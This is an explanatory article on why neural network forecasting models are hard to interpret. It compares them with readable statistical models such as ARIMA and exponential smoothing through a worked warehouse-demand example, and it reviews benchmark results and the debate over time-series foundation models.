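# Why neural network forecasting models are hard to inspect, and the methods for making them readable

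## Forecasting a time series and inspecting a forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity load or a shop's daily sales. Forecasting means estimating its later values from its earlier ones. Statisticians have long done this with models whose equations fit on a page. Neural networks now produce many forecasts, often with smaller errors, but they turn past values into a forecast through thousands or millions of learned numbers, without a rule that a planner or a doctor could read and check. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainability, try to recover such a rule, or at least a useful part of it.

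### The forecasting problem

Suppose a warehouse ships 100 units of a product on an average day, and a planner wants to predict today's demand from yesterday's demand and the demand seven days ago. These two inputs are lags, meaning past values of the series. The seven-day lag is useful because it falls on the same weekday. The horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches, here one day. The planner might also supply covariates, which are variables other than the series itself, such as the temperature or a flag for public holidays.

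To forecast several days ahead, a model can predict one day, treat that prediction as if it had happened, and repeat, or it can predict all the days at once. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain that repetition is efficient if the one-step model is right, but its errors compound. They add that predicting all the days at once avoids this problem but requires the model to capture the dependence between all the days in a single step. Repetition also makes a forecast harder to inspect, because by the third day "yesterday's demand" is itself a forecast.

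A point forecast is a single number, such as 106 units. A probabilistic forecast is a distribution over possible values, and stock decisions usually need one because running out and overstocking have different costs. Many models output a few quantiles for each day, such as the level that demand should stay below nine times in ten. As Chen and Wang point out, separate quantiles do not show how demand on one day relates to demand on another, so a planner cannot tell from them whether a high Monday tends to bring a high Tuesday. Models that sample whole future paths can show this. Chen and Wang treat every forecasting model, old or new, as an estimate of the distribution of future values given past values and any covariates.

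### Scoring a forecast

If the model forecasts 106 units and actual demand is 110, the error is 4 and the squared error is 16. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors over many forecasts. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so one error of 10 units adds as much to the total as twenty-five errors of 2.

MSE grades single numbers. For a whole distribution, forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Under the definition in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a software library, the score of a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y is

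CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E denotes an average and X and X′ are independent random draws from F. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better.

A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error, which is 4 for the forecast of 106 when the outcome is 110. A forecast that gives even odds to 100 and 112 units also has a mean of 106. Its average distance to the outcome is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, and the average distance between two draws from it is also 6. The CRPS is the first distance minus half the second, or 6 − 3 = 3. This forecast scores better than the point forecast because it placed half its probability close to the outcome. With even odds on 86 and 126, the mean is still 106, but the CRPS rises to 10.

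CRPS is a proper score, which means that a forecaster who believes demand follows some distribution G gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting G. Evaluators compare models by averaging the score over many forecasts, though the ranking can change with the choice of score. MSE and CRPS both measure only a model's outputs, so a model can do very well on either for reasons that nobody has identified.

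### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The inputs form the first layer and the forecast forms the last, with hidden neurons in between. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The textbook section *Neural network models* explains that the simplest networks have no hidden neurons and are equivalent to linear regression.

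Suppose the warehouse's demand was 120 yesterday and 90 last week, which are 20 above and 10 below the mean of 100. One hidden neuron has weights 0.5 and 0.4, so it computes 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 6. Another has weights −0.3 and 0.6 and computes −12, which the nonlinear function turns into 0. The output step multiplies the 6 by 1 and the 0 by −0.5, then adds the mean to give a forecast of 106. The pair (6, 0) is the network's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes between input and forecast.

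Hyndman and Caceres's documentation for *nnetar*, a forecasting function in R, describes networks of this type as analogous to an autoregression (a statistical model that predicts a series from its own lags) but with nonlinear functions. A network with these two lags and two hidden neurons is an NNAR(1,1,2)[7] in their notation.

Training sets the weights by starting from random values, running the network on past days with known outcomes, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the example above, actual demand was 110 and the squared error was 16. Raising the first neuron's output weight from 1 to 1.1 would lift the forecast to 106.6 and cut the squared error to 11.56. Calculus gives the best direction for all the weights at once, and training repeats the adjustment many times. Training optimizes only for low error, which is partly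 why an analyst cannot simply read the trained weights as a rule.

### Four kinds of network

Forecasting networks differ mainly in how they carry information across time. A recurrent network reads the series one step at a time, updating a hidden state from the previous state and the newest value. Information from forty days ago can reach the forecast only through forty such updates. A convolutional network instead applies the same short set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the series. For example, a filter with weights −1 and +1 on neighbouring days gives a large value wherever demand jumps from one day to the next. Further layers combine these values over longer periods.

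Transformers use attention, which lets any two positions in the input interact directly. Chen and Wang write the one-step forecast of a single attention layer as a weighted average over the lags:

forecast = Σ aᵢ(window) · v(yₜ₋ᵢ)

Here yₜ₋ᵢ is the value i days back, v is a learned transformation of it, and the weights aᵢ are never negative and sum to one. A linear autoregression gives the seven-day lag the same coefficient every day, but attention recomputes its weights from the current window of past values, so the seven-day lag may get a large weight in a steady week and almost none just after a stock shortage. Real transformers stack many such layers, so the formula describes only part of the model. Attention can also compare units larger than a single lag. PatchTST, a 2023 design, groups neighbouring values into patches, and iTransformer treats the entire history of one variable as a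 unit.

A time-series foundation model is a large network, usually a transformer, that developers pretrain on many series. It can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it, which is usually called zero-shot forecasting. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, put these models at tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, which are the weights and other learned numbers. When the planner passes in the warehouse's demand history, the forecast adapts to that history, but the parameters don't change.

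The reason to use neural forecasting models despite their opacity is accuracy. Chen and Wang compared models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks, using the public results of 14 July 2026. They scored the error in each model's predicted quantiles relative to a naive rule that repeats the value from one season earlier, so the naive rule scores 1 and lower is better. Auto-ARIMA, an automatic statistical method, scored 0.912. N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately for each task, scored 0.816, and the foundation model Chronos-2 scored 0.485, about 47% below Auto-ARIMA. A foundation model's score overstates its accuracy if the test series, or closely related ones, were in its pretraining data. Chen and Wang add that the advantage may vanish in finance. Even so, a planner who rejects opaque models on principle may lose a lot of accuracy.

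### What an analyst wants to know

People usually first ask which inputs mattered. In *PAX-TS* (2025), a paper on explaining forecasts through small changes to their inputs, a typical user asks why the forecast of productivity at 15:00 is so low. For the warehouse, an answer would include how much yesterday's 120 raised the forecast and how much last week's 90 lowered it.

Another typical question in the same paper is how to increase the trend of a forecast. This question concerns a possible change, but in retail the change has often already happened. *TimeHF 2.0* (2026), a paper on forecasting for retail supply chains, says that when a plan changes, business users need to understand which conditions matter, which products and dates the change affects, and how the forecast has moved. The paper also warns that such an explanation describes how the model responds to a different input, not the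 effect of carrying out the plan. If promotions in the training data happened to coincide with busy weeks, adding a promotion to the input will raise the forecast whether or not the promotion would increase sales.

Analysts also want to check the model's rule against what they know of the field. Most planners would expect a higher figure last week to raise today's forecast, other things equal, or at least not to lower it. The small network above breaks this expectation, though an analyst could not tell this from its sensible forecast of 106. With 80 units yesterday and 110 last week, it forecasts 94. If last week's figure rises to 120, the forecast drops to 91, because the first neuron is at zero and the second, which has a negative output weight, grows.

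A forecast can fail because the series is close to noise, which no model will predict well. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) therefore pairs explanations with a check of forecastability, a measure of how predictable a series is before anyone models it. One such check compares the series with noise of the same length and sparsity, and a series that scores below the noise is probably unpredictable. An explanation of a forecast for such a series may describe the model accurately and still be of little use. A forecast can also fail because of the model itself or because the training data left something out, such as a holiday.

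It is uncertain how well this list matches what people in companies need. *Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts*, a study at a mid-sized German energy company, started from the observation that methods for explaining forecasts exist, but it is unclear which explanations are useful to the people concerned.

### Structural and semantic opacity

*Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes structural from semantic opacity. A model is structurally opaque when we don't know how its computation produces its output, for example what role the recurrent states or the attention weights play. It is semantically opaque when we can't express its internal quantities in terms that an expert in the field uses.

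Their example is an engineer who monitors an industrial system with a model that predicts equipment failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature has passed a critical threshold), thermal stress (the accumulated exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the wear that this stress causes). The model's warning may be correct, but a printout of every number in its hidden states would give the engineer nothing to act on.

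The distinction builds on earlier philosophical work. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, calls the structural kind access opacity and attributes it to designers' secrecy, users' limited skills and the system's complexity. Of these causes, only complexity has much to do with neural networks themselves. For example, the developers of TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, have not disclosed its architecture, so outsiders could not trace its computation even if it were simple. The paper attributes semantic opacity to the fact that a network's parameters have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that made the prediction error small.

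Facchini and Termine hold that the two forms are logically independent, and the warehouse network has one without the other. Its structure is transparent, since anyone with a pencil can follow the calculation from 120 and 90 to 106. But the 6 in its hidden state is half of yesterday's excess over the mean plus four tenths of last week's, cut off at zero, and a planner who thinks about promotions and paydays has no word for that quantity. One could invent words for two neurons, but this gets harder with thousands. De Felice and colleagues make the same point with a linear system, zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ, in which each new state is a fixed matrix times the previous one. The mathematics is easy to follow, but if z is a list of learned numbers unrelated to stress or wear, the engineer still can't tell what the states mean.

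Conversely, a model might compute temperature, thermal stress and degradation as separate, correctly labelled values but link them through a dense neural network. The engineer can read every value but still cannot see how the stress led to the predicted wear. De Felice and colleagues would not call this model fully interpretable, because they want the expert to understand the relations between the quantities as well as the quantities themselves.

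De Felice and colleagues consider semantic opacity arguably the more consequential of the two, and they propose building models around named concepts from the start. That seems right for the engineer, but it is less clear for the warehouse, where the planner already understands yesterday's demand and a holiday flag and may need no names for anything between those inputs and the forecast. De Felice and colleagues accept that a transparent mechanism is enough when the inputs are already the concepts the expert reasons with, but they doubt that physiological or financial series meet this condition. For example, a clinician can relate to the onset of tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat, but may struggle to interpret "timestep 47".

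Whether a model seems opaque also depends on who is inspecting it. Facchini and Termine observe that researchers who model human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based systems, because the networks also show how something built like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a deep network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. By the same reasoning, a data scientist who maintains a demand model and a planner who uses its forecasts to order stock can disagree about whether it is a black box without either being wrong.

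## What an analyst can read in a statistical forecasting model

Suppose the planner replaces the warehouse network with a linear rule:

forecast = 20 + 0.5 × yesterday + 0.3 × same day last week

With 110 units yesterday and 90 a week ago, the forecast is 20 + 55 + 27 = 102. Ten more units yesterday always add five to the forecast, whatever last week's figure was. After a day of 80 units, the small network's forecast fell when last week's figure rose from 110 to 120. The linear rule's forecast rises from 93 to 96 for the same inputs. An analyst can tell that it will rise without calculating it, because the coefficient on last week's figure, 0.3, is positive.

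### Autoregressive and ARIMA models

The rule is an autoregression, which in general has the form

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here c is a constant, each φ is the weight on one lag, and eₜ is the part of today's demand that the lags don't predict. In the warehouse's model, φ₁ = 0.5, φ₇ = 0.3, and the other weights are zero.

If demand has a steady mean μ, then μ = 20 + 0.8μ, so μ = 100. The constant of 20 helps determine this mean and is not a minimum level of demand. Software may report either number as the constant. The statsmodels page *SARIMAX and ARIMA* explains that one routine in this Python library estimates the mean, while another estimates the mean times one minus the lag coefficient. For the warehouse, the first routine gives 100 and the second gives 20, but their forecasts are the same.

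An expert can dispute each coefficient using knowledge that is not in the data. If the warehouse has just lost a customer who took 10 units a day, the long-run mean should be 90 and the constant 18. The 0.5 coefficient adds half of yesterday's excess to today's forecast, but if that excess came from a customer stocking up early, today's demand should be lower than usual. A week after a public holiday on which the warehouse shipped 10 units instead of the usual 100, the 0.3 coefficient wrongly takes 27 units off the forecast. A planner whose Mondays are always busy would also reject the rule because it has no permanent weekday pattern: its forecasts for the distant future approach 100 on every day of the week.

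The planner can also trace the effect of a surprise. If demand comes in 10 units above the forecast today, the rule adds 5 to tomorrow's forecast, 2.5 to the next day's and only 0.2 by the sixth day. On the seventh day, the weekly lag raises the effect to 3.1. The effect eventually dies out because the two coefficients are positive and sum to less than 1, which makes the model stable. If they summed to exactly 1, every surprise would shift the forecasts permanently. With negative coefficients, the analyst has to check stability from the roots of a polynomial instead.

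Each estimated coefficient comes with a standard error. JMP's documentation for its statistics software gives a common rule of dividing the estimate by its standard error and looking for a ratio above 2 in absolute value. If the coefficient on last week's demand is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.05, the ratio is 6, well above the threshold. With a standard error of 0.2 the ratio is 1.5, and the planner can't rule out that last week's demand is irrelevant.

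The residuals, which are the model's one-day errors on past data, permit another check. They should look like white noise, with no pattern left that could have improved the forecasts. In a year of daily data, a correlation above about 0.1 between residuals seven days apart suggests that the rule has missed part of the weekly cycle. The Ljung–Box test combines several lags into one statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

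where n is the number of residuals and rₖ is their correlation at lag k. A large Q is evidence of leftover pattern. The textbook section *ARIMA modelling in R* sets the degrees of freedom at the number of lags tested minus the number of lag and error coefficients, so a test of the warehouse rule over 14 lags has 12.

An analyst can calculate prediction intervals from a formula. If the errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5, the 95% interval for the warehouse is 102 ± 9.8. For the forecast one day further ahead, the variance is 25 × (1 + 0.5²), so the interval widens to ± 11.0. These formulas leave out errors in the coefficients. According to O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, a chapter of the textbook *Time Series Analysis*, such errors matter little unless the model was fitted to few observations.

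ARIMA models extend autoregressions in two ways. They can replace the series with its day-to-day changes, a step called differencing, and they can use past errors as inputs, known as moving-average terms. An ARIMA(p,d,q) has p lags, d rounds of differencing and q past errors. For example, an ARIMA(1,1,1) is

y′ₜ = c + φy′ₜ₋₁ + θeₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where y′ₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

The constant and the differencing order, d, determine the shape of long-range forecasts. According to R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, forecasts from a model with a nonzero constant approach the mean if d = 0, follow a straight line if d = 1 and follow a quadratic curve if d = 2. A planner who doubts that demand will accelerate forever can therefore reject the d = 2 model without seeing its forecasts.

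### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of where the series stands and corrects it after each error. The simplest version has only a level ℓ:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁)

The forecast for every future day is the current level, and α is the share of each forecast error added to that level. If α is 0.2, a level of 100 followed by demand of 110 gives a new level of 102. With the same α, the level is also an average of past demand with weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, each a fifth smaller than the one before. The forecast is close to yesterday's demand when α is near 1 and barely responds to new data when α is near 0, so a planner can compare α with how fast demand actually shifts. Old observations lose their influence for any α between 0 and 2, but values above 1 give some past days negative weights, and software normally keeps α below 1.

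Fuller versions add a slope b and one seasonal effect s for each weekday. If eₜ is the error of the one-day forecast, then:

forecast for tomorrow = ℓₜ + bₜ + sₜ₋₆

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

sₜ = sₜ₋₇ + γeₜ

Suppose the level is 100, the slope is zero and the Monday effect is +8, so the forecast for Monday is 108. The warehouse ships 118, an error of 10. With α = 0.2, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the level becomes 102, the slope 0.1 and the Monday effect 9. The forecast for the following Monday is now 102 + 7 × 0.1 + 9 = 111.7. Of the 3.7-unit increase, 2 units come from the level, 0.7 from the slope and 1 from the Monday effect. Planners already think in these terms. If the extra 10 units were a one-off order, the planner can see that all three corrections are mistakes and how large each one is.

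Residual tests work as they do for ARIMA, and the additive versions also have closed-form intervals. For the simplest model, the variance of the forecast error h days ahead is σ²(1 + (h − 1)α²), where σ is the standard deviation of the one-day errors. With σ = 5 and α = 0.2, the 95% interval widens from ±9.8 one day ahead to ±11.1 eight days ahead.

### Structural state-space models

A structural model has the same components but gives each of them its own source of random change:

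yₜ = ℓₜ + sₜ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + ζₜ

sₜ = −(sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₆) + ωₜ

The last equation keeps the seven weekday effects summing to roughly zero. The parameters are the variances of ε, η, ζ and ω, which measure, in that order, how noisy a single day is, how fast the level drifts, how quickly the slope turns and how much the weekly pattern changes. A variance of zero fixes a component, so an analyst who believes that the weekly pattern never changes can set the variance of ω to zero and see whether the fit gets worse.

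The level, slope and season are states that nobody observes directly, like a network's hidden state, but the analyst chose their meanings before fitting the model. An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates each state and its standard error after every observation. If the Monday effect is 8 with a standard error of 6, the planner has little reason to believe that Mondays differ from other days. The filter also supplies prediction intervals. Analysts can add covariates, such as a promotion flag with its own coefficient in units of demand.

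The three families overlap. For example, one structural model has only a level and daily noise, with variances of 1 for the level and 20 for the noise. Once it has seen enough data, its filter corrects the level by 20% of each error, which is simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.2. The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* notes that simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,1,1). Here the moving-average coefficient, θ, is −0.8. All three models give the same forecasts, but a planner could probably understand "a fifth of each error" and not "θ = −0.8".

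### Where the rule becomes hard to read

ARIMA printouts are often hard to interpret. George (2025) tells students in *Chapter 9 ARIMA* that an ARIMA model can rarely be interpreted in terms of visible structures like trend and seasonality. In 2013 a user of the statistics language R posted an ARIMA(1,1,2) model to a mailing list and asked what its coefficients meant. They were 0.974 for the lag and −1.770 and 0.787 for the two past errors, each at least 18 times its standard error in magnitude. Ripley (2013) replied in *arima time series in R* that the explanation was already on the help page.

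An ARIMA(1,1,2) is more useful to an analyst when rewritten as exponential smoothing with a damped trend, in which the slope shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. For the user's model, the slope shrinks by 2.6% per step, with α ≈ 0.19 and β ≈ 0.013, so the level moves by about a fifth of each forecast error and the slope barely responds. The user could have compared this behavior with the series. An ARIMA(3,1,4) can't be rewritten as a standard smoothing model.

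Seasonal ARIMA models multiply their daily and weekly parts together, which creates lags that the printout doesn't list. For example, a model with a daily coefficient of 0.5, a weekly coefficient of 0.3 and a mean of 100 forecasts 35 + 0.5 × yesterday's value + 0.3 × the value seven days ago − 0.15 × the value eight days ago. A planner who read only the two listed coefficients would miss the eight-day term.

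Plain lag coefficients can mislead when the lags are correlated. If yesterday's demand and last week's have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation. Fitting the warehouse rule to a different year might then swap the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.5. Both versions give the same forecast when the two lags are equal, so it is hard to tell them apart using data in which the lags are nearly always close. But if demand was 110 yesterday and 90 last week, one version forecasts 102 and the other 98, and each gives more weight to a different day.

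A company with thousands of products usually lets software choose the models. *ARIMA modelling in R* points out that R's automatic algorithm covers only the middle steps of modelling and leaves others, including the residual checks, to the analyst. Few companies will do these checks thousands of times. The software may also choose models of different orders for two similar products, in which case understanding one model helps little with the other.

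Averaging several models often improves accuracy but makes the rule even harder to read. If the planner averages the linear rule with exponential smoothing at α = 0.2, ten more units yesterday add 3.5 to the forecast, a figure that appears in neither model's printout. This effect is easy to calculate for two simple models, but harder for an average of many automatically chosen ones.

A readable model can also be wrong. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, tested 21 models on 100 forecasting tasks and reported skill scores, the percentage by which a model reduces error relative to the seasonal naive rule. AutoETS, which selects an exponential smoothing model automatically, had a skill of 2.3% for point forecasts but −26.8% for predicted quantiles. On Hugging Face's *BOOM leaderboard*, which covers server-monitoring data, AutoETS similarly had 16% less point error than a naive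 forecast but almost twice its CRPS. The problem was evidently in the predicted spread. Exponential smoothing has some of the clearest interval formulas in forecasting, but they are valid only when the model's assumptions hold.

### What readability costs in accuracy

For a long time, forecasters seemed to lose little accuracy by using statistical models. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. Most of the other leading entries averaged statistical models, and pure machine-learning entries did badly. In the M5 competition two years later, which used Walmart's sales data, the leaders mostly used large sets of decision trees trained across many products at once. These sets of trees are no easier to read than neural networks.

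In 2023 Zeng and colleagues published DLinear, which splits the recent past into a moving average and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each and adds the results. Every forecast is a weighted sum of past values, yet the model outperformed several elaborate transformers of the time on the standard long-horizon benchmarks. It is not as readable as the warehouse rule, though, because with 336 past values and 96 future ones it has 64,512 weights.

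People have drawn quite different conclusions from DLinear. The blogger shako (2026), in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, takes it as a sign that these datasets contain little nonlinear structure to find. But the benchmark was narrow. Shchur and colleagues count nine datasets in it and mention criticism that it over-represents similar data and uses unrealistic set-ups. PatchTST, a transformer published the same year, had lower errors than DLinear on much of the same data. The result showed that particular transformers were poor forecasters, which is weaker than showing that neural networks have nothing to add. (Evidence from hidden states, covered later, also bears on why linear models compete so well.)

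Statistical models were still competitive in some domains a year later. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, ranked 18 methods in each of seven domains. Auto-ARIMA placed in the top six in two domains, ahead of several pretrained models, and between 12th and 16th in the other five.

By late 2026 pretrained models had a large lead. *t₀* (2026), a technical report on a new forecasting model, says that traditional statistical systems on the public leaderboards are systematically outperformed. In its GIFT-Eval table, Google's TimesFM-3.0 ranks first among models used without fitting, with a quantile error of 0.456 relative to the seasonal naive rule. That is half of Auto-ARIMA's score in Chen and Wang's comparison.

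The gap is smaller for point forecasts. These are some of the skill scores from Shchur and colleagues, where higher is better:

| Model | Type | Skill, quantiles (%) | Skill, point forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | pretrained network | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TFT | network trained for each task | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| CatBoost | decision trees | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| AutoARIMA | statistical | 21.3 | 11.6 |
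| Statistical ensemble | average of statistical models | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| AutoTheta | statistical | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| AutoETS | statistical | −26.8 | 2.3 |

Chronos-2's point forecast error is about 23% lower than that of the ensemble, the best statistical entry for point forecasts. Compared with AutoARIMA, which gives a single readable equation for each series, Chronos-2's error is 27% lower for point forecasts and 33% lower for quantile forecasts. DLinear was not among the 21 models. Networks designed to be readable, which a later section covers, may give up less accuracy.

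The comparison put the statistical models at some disadvantage. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them only the last 1,000 observations and capped the season length at 200 steps, which is too short for five-minute data, where a daily cycle takes 288 steps. AutoARIMA and the ensemble also ran out of time on four tasks each and received the naive rule's score on those tasks. These disadvantages probably explain some of the gap, but they mostly affect high-frequency data, and the ranking of models hardly changed when every frequency group had equal weight.

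Differences among the leading pretrained models matter much less. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compared its own model with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1 on GIFT-Eval, and every confidence interval for the ratio of their errors included 1. A planner who wants a pretrained model can reasonably choose one for reasons other than accuracy.

The highest-ranked systems on GIFT-Eval combine models. Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, ranked 130 entries as of 14 September 2026. The top two were agentic, meaning they use AI agents or language models to reason about, produce or select forecasts. Their own system, a fixed table that assigns pretrained models to each task, came third, while Chronos-2 used alone came 44th. Anyone can audit the table row by row, but the models it assigns remain opaque.

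### The dispute over foundation models

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) accepts that pretrained models have changed how organizations produce forecasts, but not that they have been shown, by such leaderboards or otherwise, to be more accurate in general. One of his complaints is that papers often compare their models with badly tuned statistical methods. Another is that test data may have leaked into training. He cites Meyer and colleagues, who counted 401 datasets used across 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Even an unseen series may have gone through the same shocks as the training series, such as the COVID pandemic.

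Leakage is a serious problem, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole lead. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a family of models whose base versions trained only on synthetic series and on server metrics from Datadog, a monitoring company. On release, its three largest models ranked first among foundation models on GIFT-Eval, which includes energy, retail and weather data, though the developers had tuned the training settings on GIFT-Eval's validation data. *t₀* also reports results on TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets chosen to lie outside public training collections. TimesFM-3.0's error is 46% below the seasonal naive rule's on TIME, compared with 54% below on GIFT-Eval. The smaller advantage on TIME may reflect leakage or just harder data, but it is still large. Hyndman's worry about shared shocks still applies, since the series in TIME cover 2020 to 2025.

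Hyndman also describes ETS (exponential smoothing), ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of them as cheap, fast and easy to explain. In fev-bench, however, Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series on a graphics processor, while AutoTheta took 3.3 seconds on ordinary processors and the statistical ensemble took 147. The stronger reasons to use statistical models are that they are easier to explain and can spare a company from renting hardware or depending on a vendor.

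Hyndman advises testing models on one's own data by forecasting from successive past dates. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. They selected models by how well the models handled specific features, such as trend or changing seasonality. On real series with the relevant feature, these models outperformed the ones they would have chosen from the overall leaderboard.

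A more radical objection is that a universal forecasting model makes no sense in principle. In *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that time series share a format but not a meaning. A spike in a share price means something unrelated to a spike in a heart trace. In their example, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could come from a drifting random walk or from a controlled system settling towards a target of 10. A model given only the numbers would have to hedge between the two continuations.

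The example doesn't quite work. A system that closes a fixed fraction of its distance to 10 takes ever smaller steps, so after 1 and 2 it would reach about 2.9, not 3. Noise could hide the difference in five observations, but less easily in thousands. Toto 2.0 is also hard to reconcile with this argument, because a model trained on server metrics and synthetic data should not forecast retail sales well if the domains have so little in common. Dai and colleagues attribute such successes to memorization, leakage and metrics that reward smooth forecasts, but memorization is a poor explanation for Toto 2.0, given its training data.

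Their argument about outside events is better. A model given only past demand, however large, cannot predict a policy change or a competitor's closure. But many pretrained models now accept covariates. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates that vary over time, Chronos-2's skill was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Covariates help when someone has recorded the event and supplied it to the model, but often no one has.

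shako, who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, makes a more modest complaint, that foundation models reduce error by only about a third relative to the seasonal naive rule. This matches the point forecasts on fev-bench, though the reduction for quantiles is now closer to half. shako also objects that Google's model barely beats N-BEATS, a network that ran on a desktop computer in 2019. On GIFT-Eval, at least, the gap is wide, since Chronos-2's quantile error is about 41% below that of N-BEATS.

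shako predicts that general AI agents will instead study each forecasting problem and fit something closer to a structural model. For a planner the attraction is obvious. The agent would deliver an equation with a level, weekday effects and perhaps a promotion coefficient, and the planner could run all the usual checks on it. Dai and colleagues want something related, with a language model that interprets outside events and chooses how to respond while a separate solver computes the numbers. They consider today's agents, which mainly automate feature engineering, model selection and coding, far from sufficient.

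The leaderboards provide only indirect evidence for this proposal. Agentic systems lead GIFT-Eval, but *t₀* notes that such entries generally route between, combine or search over pretrained forecasters. Their success supports choosing a method for each problem, but not structural models in particular. An agent restricted to structural models would start with roughly the accuracy of the statistical entries and would have to make up the difference with knowledge of the problem, such as a planned promotion or a lost customer. It would also be selecting the model automatically, so the planner could check the resulting equation but might not be able to check why the agent preferred it.

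## How a neural network hides its forecasting rule

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, like the warehouse's linear rule, and anyone with the weights and enough time could compute its forecasts by hand. The hard part is turning the formula into statements such as "ten more units yesterday add five to the forecast". This is hard for several separate reasons, some of which already apply to a network with two hidden neurons.

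### A network with no single coefficient

Let a be yesterday's deviation from the mean of 100, and b the deviation on the same day last week. A small network computes

sum unit = max(0, a + b)

difference unit = max(0, a − b)

forecast = 100 + 0.6 × sum unit + 0.2 × difference unit

Suppose demand was 110 yesterday and 96 last week, so a = 10 and b = −4. The sum unit is 6, the difference unit is 14, and the forecast is 100 + 3.6 + 2.8 = 106.4. One more unit of demand yesterday would raise both hidden units by 1 and the forecast by 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. But if last week's figure had been 120, a − b would be −10 and the difference unit would be stuck at zero. The extra unit yesterday would then add only 0.6. Two quieter days give two more answers:

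| Yesterday | Same day last week | Forecast | Weight on yesterday | Weight on last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 96 | 106.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 120 | 118.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 104 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 96 | 90 | 101.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The lines a = b and a = −b divide the possible inputs into four wedges. Inside each wedge the network follows a single linear rule, and the rule changes at the borders. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear and the wedges its linear regions. If the four regions were equally common, the average weight on yesterday would be 0.4, a weight the network does not use on any day.

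Even the right weight for a given day holds only for small changes. At 90 and 104 the weight on yesterday is zero, which could mislead a planner, because ten more units yesterday would have raised the forecast to 102.4. The first six units add nothing, and the last four add 0.6 each.

With only two hidden units, the planner can still find the network's faults by hand. The network never forecasts below 100, because neither unit can be negative and both output weights are positive. In the last row, a busier day last week lowers the forecast.

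Danish, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Lens*, a study of networks that forecast household energy use, trace the black-box problem to the nonlinear function. Before it, each neuron is a weighted sum, which they consider fully explainable. After it, they regard the layer as a black box. That seems too strong, since the two-unit network is nonlinear and the table describes it completely. The nonlinear function creates the pieces, and the trouble comes when there are many pieces and each neuron mixes many inputs. Danish and colleagues do find a lot of mixing. Most neurons in the first layers of their networks responded to several inputs, and in deeper layers over 90% were of a similarly mixed kind. (Networks may also represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.)

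### How the pieces multiply

With two inputs, each hidden unit draws one line across the plane, and the unit is at zero on one side of it. Two lines make four regions. A third line can cross both of them and add three more, a fourth can add four, and so on. By the formula in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), m lines make at most

m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1

regions. For 64 units this is 2,016 + 64 + 1 = 2,081, and each region can have its own pair of weights on yesterday and last week.

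To get that many regions, the units need their own constants, such as the −5 in max(0, a + b − 5), which shift the lines so that they don't all cross at one point. In the small network, both lines pass through the point where demand was average on both days. If all 64 lines passed through that point, they would form at most 128 regions, according to a formula in *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021).

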